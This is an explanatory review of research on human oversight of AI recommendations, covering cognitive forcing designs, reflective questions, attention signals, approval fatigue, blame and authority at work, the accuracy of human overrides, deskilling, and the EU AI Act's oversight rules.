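Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three kinds of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it. The table shows how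 participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped considerably when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that people given correct advice chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and 67% with a forcing design. That drop offset most of the gain from resisting wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether deciding first works better than waiting.

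Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices by almost the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more on the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Success rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, and only the first increase was significant.

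The researchers also reported a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. But in direct comparisons of the designs, participants rated the forcing designs significantly worse only for complexity (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system fell significantly only among people high in need for cognition, who also benefited most from the forcing designs.

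### How often the advice is wrong

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice looks most useful in experiments where the AI is often wrong. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) compared two groups of trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 148 people in all. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group decided before seeing advice drafted with GPT-4, and the other saw the advice first.

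Half of the advice was deliberately misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

| | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
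| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

The group that saw the advice first was also told to reread each scenario before giving a final answer, but this evidently didn't help as much as making an independent judgment first. When the advice was misleading, the trainees who decided before seeing it did about as well as a third group that had no AI.

In Yan's experiment, half the advice was wrong, and deciding first raised average accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. If only 10% of the advice had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, the gain would have been 0.7 points (64.0% compared with 63.3%). If less than about 6% had been wrong, deciding first would have slightly lowered accuracy. This threshold is very uncertain, because the small difference that deciding first made when the advice was good was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible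 with a larger loss or a small gain. Even so, a bank whose system is right 95% of the time shouldn't expect a gain close to 7.6 points.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a much more accurate AI. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In the first experiment, 80 people always saw the AI's answer for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it for only 26.5% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both halves.

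People followed advice more often when they had requested it than when it was always visible, which suggests they requested it when they were unsure. When they didn't request it, they avoided its errors but also missed its corrections. In the second experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer and could request a score showing how similar the two faces were. They apparently requested the score when they doubted the AI, and often then rejected correct advice. The score didn't improve overall accuracy either.

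In the third experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. This saves time, because nobody has to reconsider a decision the AI agrees with. Participants were right 93.2% of the time, compared with about 92.3% when the advice was always visible, but the difference was not significant. The AI alone would have been right 92.5% of the time.

This design misses errors that people share with the AI. When the AI was wrong, people made the same mistake on their own 26% of the time, and nothing prompted them to look again. Including the cases where they gave in to wrong advice, they shared an AI error in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when the advice was always visible. So Kokje and colleagues' design helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, the reverse of what Yan found. One reason may be that a one-word verdict on two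 faces shapes how people see a case less than a professional-sounding paragraph about a quiet student does.

Forcing can also fail in more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

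### Questions in place of answers

The bank's system could also ask Ada a question, such as "Could anything other than lost work explain the three months without income?" She would have to examine an assumption behind the recommendation before deciding whether to accept it. This is one of the few designs aimed at reframing.

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, propose a "reflection machine" that would ask professionals such questions. They start from Socratic questioning, a teaching method that uses a series of questions to reveal what someone takes for granted. An existing classification sorts Socratic questions by what they address, such as the purpose of a line of thought, the information behind it, its assumptions or its consequences. They combine this classification with a list of questions that users ask about AI and a ranking of thinking skills from education.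 They use the ranking to argue that answering the questions should take more than recall.

The resulting taxonomy lists ten elements of a decision that a question can address. To explore where the model changes its recommendation, the system might ask a doctor whether the same treatment would suit a patient five years older. It might also ask how the recommendation compares with the doctor's own assumptions, or whether a particular fact about the patient is relevant. The taxonomy helps designers write varied questions, but it isn't evidence that any of them improve decisions.

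Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) that did test the effect of questions. People saw the same causal explanations either as statements or as questions. For example, the statement that a patient has a disease because of a symptom would become a question about whether the symptom necessarily means the patient has the disease. People were better at judging whether the information was logically valid when it came as a question. Such a question could help Ada recognise that three months without income don't prove Marta is a bad risk, but Ada might still not know whether to lend to her.

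Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues later built a prototype for treating chronic back pain, described in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (2026). It shows predictions for three treatments alongside questions based on the patient's data, such as whether it matters that the patient is 47, which is close to a warning threshold of 50. Another question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted success of surgery from about 23% to 46%.

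Six spine specialists who tried the prototype mostly doubted that the questions would help them reflect. They already considered previous operations routinely, and thought the patient's age less important. But they thought the questions could remind them at the end of a long day, or teach less experienced colleagues how the system works. For example, an operation 20 years ago may lower the predicted success of surgery even though that operation hardly matters any more.

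The specialists' objection shows a problem with standard questions. If Ada sees the same question with every application, it works like a general warning and she will soon have a standard answer. A more specific question is harder to dismiss, but it can also steer her. Asking only what speaks against a loan, for instance, would push her towards rejection. The team also used a language model to write questions, and a few of these mentioned facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels.

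Fischer and colleagues want to evaluate such tools partly by asking users whether the tool helped them compare options or notice their assumptions. The answers would capture some of the reframing that accuracy measures miss, but as with other self-ratings, users may misjudge how much the tool helped.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions help people find errors. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

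One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no questions. People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than those who considered what-ifs, who missed the most. But neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions, so these comparisons don't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

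The results are harder to interpret because the researchers' adjusted analysis reverses the order of the four groups, with significantly lower odds of accurate feedback for people who looked for assumptions than for those without questions. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. Both reversals would appear if the researchers had accidentally coded wrong answers as right, and in that case the assumption questions did help. Otherwise, those questions may have done harm. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them missed the most errors.

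### Signals that name no action

A system can also flag what to check without recommending a decision. Ada might see "Unusual income pattern: check the statements" instead of "Reject". She would still have to find out what was unusual and decide what it meant, but she would know which application needed a closer look.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only flagged the moment as critical (an "attention signal"). In the remaining games, players had no AI help.

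Both signals led to better results than no AI, and action signals improved the immediate move more. But INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that players who had just received an action signal made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them. Players did better on these moves after an attention signal. The article gives no figures for the later moves, so it is hard to judge how much the later mistakes offset the immediate benefit.

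The researchers think action signals made players put in less effort, and one participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. The moves themselves may also have caused difficulty. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong model's best action assumes equally good follow-up actions, which a person may fail to find. A player who copies such a move can end up in a position they don't understand, however hard they try.

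The explanations suggest different remedies. If players are being lazy, the system should make them work out the move themselves. If the problem is that the recommended move leads to an unfamiliar position, the system could recommend a slightly weaker move that the player knows how to follow up. A loan officer who approves an unusual repayment plan on the AI's advice could similarly not know what to do when the borrower misses a payment and the AI offers no further help.

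Attention signals worked best for strong players, who got over 70% of the benefit that action signals gave them. Weaker players gained less, because knowing that a move matters doesn't help much if you can't find a good one. The same is probably true of Ada, who can follow up a warning about bank statements but might only worry about one on an obscure tax rule.

Chess engines also identify critical moments very reliably. A hospital's sepsis system doesn't, and half of its attention signals could be false alarms. In Henderson, the AI only flagged the patient, and the hospital's protocol turned the flag into an instruction to give fluids. The hospital could have kept the same AI and required a bedside examination first, though this would have caused some delay for patients who needed fluids at once.

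### Letting people change the output

In another design, the system gives an estimate that the user can raise or lower before submitting. The user has to judge how far off the estimate is, not just whether to accept it. In 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

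Greater use doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to predict from short profiles how well others had done in a maths test. Participants could choose an estimate from another person or from a statistical model that Dietvorst and colleagues had developed. The two estimates were almost identical, and participants knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

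When participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. But the adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, according to *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' post on Oxford Law Blogs, although the loss was not statistically significant for the algorithm's estimates alone. People were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and changed them by less when they did.

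The reason is easier to see in a formula. Suppose an estimate is $e$ points too high and a person lowers it by $a$ points. The remaining error is $e - a$, and its square is $e^2 - 2ae + a^2$. Averaged over many estimates, the adjustments therefore change the squared error by

$$\overline{a^2} - 2\,\overline{ae}$$

The first term always adds error, because every adjustment moves the estimate away from where it was. The second reduces error only if people tend to lower estimates that are too high and raise those that are too low. If they adjust in random directions, the second term averages zero and accuracy falls. For example, if estimates are typically 20 points off, random adjustments of 8 points raise the average squared error from 400 to 464, and the typical error to about 21.5 points.

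An organisation might accept this loss if adjustable estimates persuaded enough people to use the algorithm. Suppose that people who don't use it are typically 28 points off, and that letting people adjust its estimates raises its use from 66% to 73%. If the adjustments are random and 8 points in size, the average squared error across everyone rises from 531 to 550, despite the extra use. If the organisation limits adjustments to 5 points and just as many people use the algorithm, the error is 522, lower than with no adjustments. A tighter limit can therefore be better than a looser one, but it also stops people from fully correcting a serious error.

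Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between two outside estimates, so the study doesn't show how many people would have preferred an algorithm to their own judgement. They also knew only what was in the test-takers' short profiles. Ada was in a better position when she corrected Marta's record, because she had a bank statement that the system had not used. A bank could let officers make this kind of correction if they give a source, without letting them raise the final score because it feels too low.

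### Why repeated confirmations lose their effect

The least demanding step is confirmation, where the user clicks "Approve" or "Reject" in response to the system's proposal. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, often use this step before they act. It is meant to make people check each action, but they can click a button without reading anything.

Suppose one in every 200 actions that an agent asks a user to approve would do harm. Checking a request properly takes 30 seconds and catches half of the harmful ones. Checking then takes 100 minutes for each harmful action that comes up, or 200 minutes for each one caught. Approving everything is quicker if a typical mistake takes an hour to repair, but careful checking is well worth the time if a mistake could delete a company's customer records.

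Approval fatigue is the tendency to check less carefully as requests accumulate. A user who has approved 150 harmless requests has good reason to expect that the next one is probably harmless too. Clicking "Approve" becomes a habit, and the user may approve a request to delete records without checking it if it looks like all the others. Adding a harder step to every request may not help for long, because people can learn to get through that quickly as well. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, and connects this with alert fatigue among physicians.

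A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because in this example someone who checked perfectly would still approve 99.5% of requests. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to plant harmful requests early and late in a long session and see whether people caught fewer of the later ones. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study reviewed AI plans much as an agent's user might, but five tasks are too few to show what happens after hundreds.

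Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful, and a filter selects 50 for approval, including four of the harmful ones. The user sees a harmful action in every 12 or 13 requests instead of every 200, and so has good reason to read each one. The fifth harmful action goes ahead unseen, but a user reviewing all 1,000 requests might well have approved it anyway, and some of the other four too.

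## Authority, time, blame and expertise at work

A user may find something wrong with an approval request and approve it anyway. In Henderson, the charge nurse told Hart to go ahead with the fluids even after he had pointed out the catheter. He refused, but another nurse might have obeyed. People who doubt an AI's output may lack the authority to depart from it or the time to check it. They may fear being blamed if they override it and are wrong. Or they may know nothing about the case beyond what the system shows them, so they can't tell what the right answer is.

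These obstacles need different remedies. Permission to overrule the scoring system won't help Ada much if she has three minutes for each loan application, and extra time is wasted if her manager reverses every override.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

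### Ten Italian firms in a crisis

Lo Conte and colleagues looked for such conditions in ten large and medium-sized Italian firms that had used AI during crises between 2020 and 2024. Over eight months they interviewed executives, data scientists and crisis managers and read internal documents. In three firms they also watched simulations or reviews of past crises and analysed logs of how staff had used the AI.

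Staff at some organisations readily changed what the AI proposed. In a healthcare organisation, emergency staff routinely modified its recommendations about which patients to treat first, to allow for sudden arrivals and ethical considerations. At an energy firm, operators noticed that the AI underestimated peak demand when political events drove demand up, and they overrode it. Like Hart, they knew something relevant that the system had apparently not taken into account.

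At two other firms, staff trusted their dashboards during cybersecurity and logistics crises, intervened late and recovered more slowly than they might have. Both firms had rigid hierarchies or technical teams that worked apart from other staff, as did a utility whose AI wrongly predicted which areas would flood, so it sent out too few people. The utility later found that the training data lacked recent terrain data, but it held no single unit accountable. This lack of accountability was common across the sectors, because technical teams owned the AI systems while business units made the decisions.

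The paper lists four things that helped people question AI:

- tools that explain the AI's output
- crisis teams that combine IT, operations and strategy
- procedures for taking ethical concerns to someone senior
- training in realistic simulations

One bank trained its staff to challenge its model under stress, partly through exercises in which they tried to make the model fail. Three firms required a person to approve any high-impact AI decision.

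The two barriers on the list are a lack of authority to interpret the AI's output and a fear of blame for questioning it. Neither corresponds to any of the four conditions that Lo Conte and colleagues took from earlier literature. A firm could have excellent interactive interfaces and a cognitively diverse, ethically literate staff who trust the AI only as much as they should, and still punish anyone who disagreed with it.

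But the evidence is thin. Lo Conte and colleagues don't report how many people they interviewed, and they leave the development of scales to measure how ready people are to interpret AI to future research. They give no recovery times or forecast errors, and don't say whether patients did better after staff changed the triage recommendations.

They also judged the firms' behaviour knowing how the crises had ended. If the dashboards had been right, the same late intervention might have looked like sensible restraint. The firms that trusted their dashboards were also hierarchical or divided, so the cases can't show which feature caused the delay, or whether those crises were simply harder.

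### Three radiology departments

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months from January 2019, documented over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

Each of the three departments had an AI tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its output. The radiologists always made their own judgement before looking at the AI's, and in every department the two usually differed. This made the radiologists less certain, because they couldn't tell why the AI's result was different.

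| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI | High | High | Lower |
| What the AI showed | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it | Dismissed it after a brief look | Looked at the same X-ray again |
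| Effect on the final judgement | Often changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

The lung radiologists used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the AI's claim to their own knowledge. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan. A shape that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast to judge the tissue's density and checked earlier scans to see whether the spot had grown.

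One radiologist was puzzled by three of the AI's marks on areas he had not flagged. After investigating them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist quickly recognised two marks as normal parts of protruding bones. Both questioned the AI without any explanation from it, by going back to evidence they could examine themselves.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their AI often marked harmless calcium deposits or scars, and after years of this, most of the radiologists were convinced that checking the marks wasn't worth the time. If they were worried about an area the AI had not marked, they still sent the patient for further tests.

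To estimate bone age, the radiologists compared the hand X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave answers like "11 years 8 months", which they could not check. In one case, a radiologist estimated eight to nine years and the AI estimated nearly ten. She went back over the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate. The developers' method could have shown which parts of the hand most influenced the AI's estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

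Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the differences: whether the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other evidence was. The lung radiologists were busy too, but they thought the AI caught nodules they would miss, and they could check its marks against plenty of evidence in the scans. The study covered only three departments, so it can't show which reason mattered most.

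It also can't show which department used its AI best, because the researchers didn't know what happened to the patients. The breast radiologists may have missed useful corrections, or they may have been right to ignore a tool that raised too many false alarms. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague later judged it benign. Following the AI might have spared that patient the extra tests, but one case doesn't show how often this happened.

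The study points to a limit of making people decide before they see the AI's advice. Everyone in this hospital did so, and in two departments it mostly led them to keep their first answer. Deciding first reveals where people disagree with the AI, but they still need time and evidence to resolve the disagreement.

### What senior managers say they do

Senior managers can set more of their own rules than radiologists, who have to work with the tools and schedules their hospital gives them. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis asked senior managers how they kept control of decisions made with AI. They invited 1,256 top managers of large Italian organisations to answer ten open questions by email, and 122 sent usable replies. Two focus groups, one of academics and one of managers, then discussed the results.

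The researchers divide a decision into four phases, and the managers described different ways of staying in charge in each:

- **Frame:** people decide what the problem is and which data the AI may use. Some managers kept certain areas of knowledge away from it.
- **Evaluate:** they compare the AI's options with past cases and expert opinion. Some organisations kept "why-not logs" of the suggestions they had rejected.
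- **Commit:** they choose and give their reasons. One manager said they sometimes ignored suggestions "not because they're wrong, but because they're misaligned".
- **Enact:** they let the AI carry out routine actions within limits and audit what it does.

The first phase is the most useful addition to research on overriding, which usually starts after the AI has given an answer. A manager who writes down the aim before opening the dashboard can more easily notice that the AI has answered a different question. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis recommend this, along with what they call a "legitimacy bandwidth", which is permission to choose a lower-scoring option if one can justify it by its purpose.

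The replies show what managers consider good practice, but not how often they follow it. Written answers about past decisions leave out hesitation and deference, as the researchers acknowledge, and few executives would volunteer that they let the software decide. All the respondents were executives or top managers, who have more authority than most people who use AI at work. Lower-level employees at the same firms might have described much less freedom to disagree. The paper also reports its analysis inconsistently, giving the number of themes as 23, 17 and 18 in different places.

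### How blame changes the decision

Someone with formal authority to override an AI may still have good personal reasons not to. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a probability $p$ that an alert is wrong. If she follows a wrong alert she suffers blame $F$, and if she overrides a right one she suffers blame $O$. Following the alert then costs her $pF$ on average and overriding it costs her $(1-p)O$, so to avoid blame she should override only if

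$$p > \frac{O}{O + F}$$

If a hospital blames a clinician five times as much for wrongly overriding an alert as for following a wrong one, she needs to be more than 83% sure that the alert is wrong before overriding it is the safer choice for her. If both mistakes harm patients equally, overriding is better for patients once she is more than 50% sure. When she is between 50% and 83% sure, she may therefore follow an alert that she believes is probably wrong. Training her to recognise wrong alerts would not close the gap between these thresholds. Blaming staff mainly for following wrong alerts would not solve the problem either, because they would then override too many correct ones.

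This is consistent with evidence from bail hearings in the United States, where judges got an algorithm's explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an account of this research, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The judges were therefore not simply responding to new information about the defendant's risk.

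Albright suggests that recommendations change how much blame judges risk for certain decisions. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed a recommendation for leniency can point to it in their defense. The study doesn't measure blame directly, so judges may also have changed their decisions for other reasons, such as treating the recommendation as official policy.

An organisation can also protect an AI system's reputation by letting the person who operates it take the blame for its failures. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs damage in a crash to protect the driver. Three of the Italian firms required a person to sign off on every important AI decision, which could have this effect if that person has no real chance to examine the decision.

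Performance targets can discourage employees from overriding automated decisions, even when overrides are allowed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to review the notices and had the power to stop them. But the European Union paper reports that management set targets for the volume of notices, and that many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

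### Overrides with known outcomes

Removing these obstacles would lead to more overrides, but decisions would improve only if enough of those overrides were right. A few studies have checked this in real work.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test recommended applicants, but managers could hire someone else. Managers who appeared to override the test more often than others with similar applicants hired people who, on average, left their jobs sooner. The managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, but hourly output data from some of the firms gave little support to that explanation.

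The comparison shows that frequent overriding was a bad sign in these firms. Because it is between managers, it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made few may have chosen them well.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whom to release before trial with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would commit misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

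A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. For each person the judge releases from outside that group, she detains someone in it. The swap helps only if the person she releases is less likely to commit misconduct than the person she detains.

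Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar group of defendants. Lenient judges released nearly all the defendants with low scores, which shows how often such people commit misconduct when they are free. The researchers compared lenient and strict judges to estimate what would have happened if the judges had released everyone below a given score.

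On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some scores that differed from those the tool should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The result shows that people can notice a malfunction, but not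 that they can predict danger to a child better than a properly working tool.

### What the best judges knew

The skilled bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so an override log would have shown no obvious difference between the best judges and the worst. The skilled judges also had similar years of experience and political affiliations to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

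Angelova and colleagues think the difference came from private information, meaning facts the judge had and the algorithm didn't. To test this, they built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded data. If a judge only applied consistent habits to those data, this model should do about as well as she did. The skilled judges did better than the model, which suggests they added something useful from outside the data. The other judges did worse than the model, so whatever they added mostly made their decisions less accurate.

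In a survey, the skilled judges said they paid more attention to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail. The other judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records were consistent with the survey, showing that skilled judges set money bail less often and were much more likely to require treatment or counselling instead.

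The less skilled judges also overreacted to striking events that had no bearing on the next defendant. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable benefit.

A person who knows a fact the algorithm lacks therefore also has to judge how much that fact matters. Hart's catheter was good private information because it bore directly on whether the fluids were safe. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. Requiring people to give a reason for every override would stop the baseless ones but still allow many that rest on weak reasons.

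Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine. Doctors who departed from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, mostly had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

The bail results also complicate Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis's proposal that organisations turn the reasons for overrides into training data. In this city, an algorithm that treated every override as a correction would mostly have learned the judges' mistakes. Training only on overrides that later turned out well would be safer.

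Organisations could likewise give more freedom to people with good records, but such a record takes a long time to build. Suppose 60% of someone's overrides are right in a yes-or-no task, where more than half must be right to improve on the AI. After 25 overrides, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, so a manager can't tell this person from someone who is guessing. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 100 overrides. Someone who overrides the AI once a week would need nearly two years to make that many, and the AI would probably have changed by then.

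### How people lose the skill to disagree

People can judge an AI's output only if they have some knowledge of their own, and regular use of AI may erode that knowledge. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, pointed out that companies automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well.

Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, propose that people maintain their skills by checking AI answers. Someone who works out why an answer differs from what they expected has to examine their own understanding, while someone who accepts it finishes the task but learns little. They expect this difference to be largest among people with intermediate skills. Novices often can't see what is wrong with an answer, and experts can usually check it quickly.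 People in between may sense that something is wrong, and they improve if they investigate but stop improving if they defer to the AI.

Varone and colleagues also argue that workplaces that reward speed and looking error-free discourage checking, especially among novices who don't want to seem incompetent. So the same pressures that stop people from overriding an AI today may leave them less able to do so later. These are propositions for future research. The only new data are early interviews with 16 university staff and students who use AI for programming. Most stressed that checking matters but admitted that they don't always do it.

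*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) provides more direct evidence of skill loss. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

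The doctors may have got used to the AI pointing out polyps and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they recognised its mistakes. The two skills are probably related, because a doctor who no longer searches carefully is unlikely to notice a polyp the AI has missed.

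AI doesn't always have this effect. The Chinese medical trainees who used AI only while learning to read lung scans later read them slightly more accurately without it than trainees who had never used it. The AI may have taught these beginners something they didn't yet know, whereas experienced doctors have more skill to lose.

### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

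Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In principle, this addresses several obstacles people face at work.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias badly. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and the developer has the duty to make people aware of it. But the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and other working conditions affect how people respond to the system. For example, the developer of a mammogram tool can warn radiologists about the bias in the manual, but can't give them more than three minutes per patient.

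Awareness is also a weak requirement, because general warnings have helped little in some experiments. An authority would also find it hard to prove that automation bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both developers and users of AI responsible.

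None of these duties apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper explains why formal oversight often fails and lists twelve mistaken assumptions, each with an example. It is not a legal interpretation of the Act.

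| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand over unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
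| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam grades couldn't change the algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
| Operators have suitable ways to override | Polish job advisers faced heavy workloads and managers who discouraged overrides |
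| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Doctors often lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in using a risk score for domestic violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
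| Operators have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets for issuing debt notices |

These examples show that the causes of failed oversight vary a great deal. A better interface might have helped the Boeing pilots, but probably not the Robodebt staff. The Supervisor chose the examples because oversight failed, so they don't show how often it fails or what would have prevented the failures.

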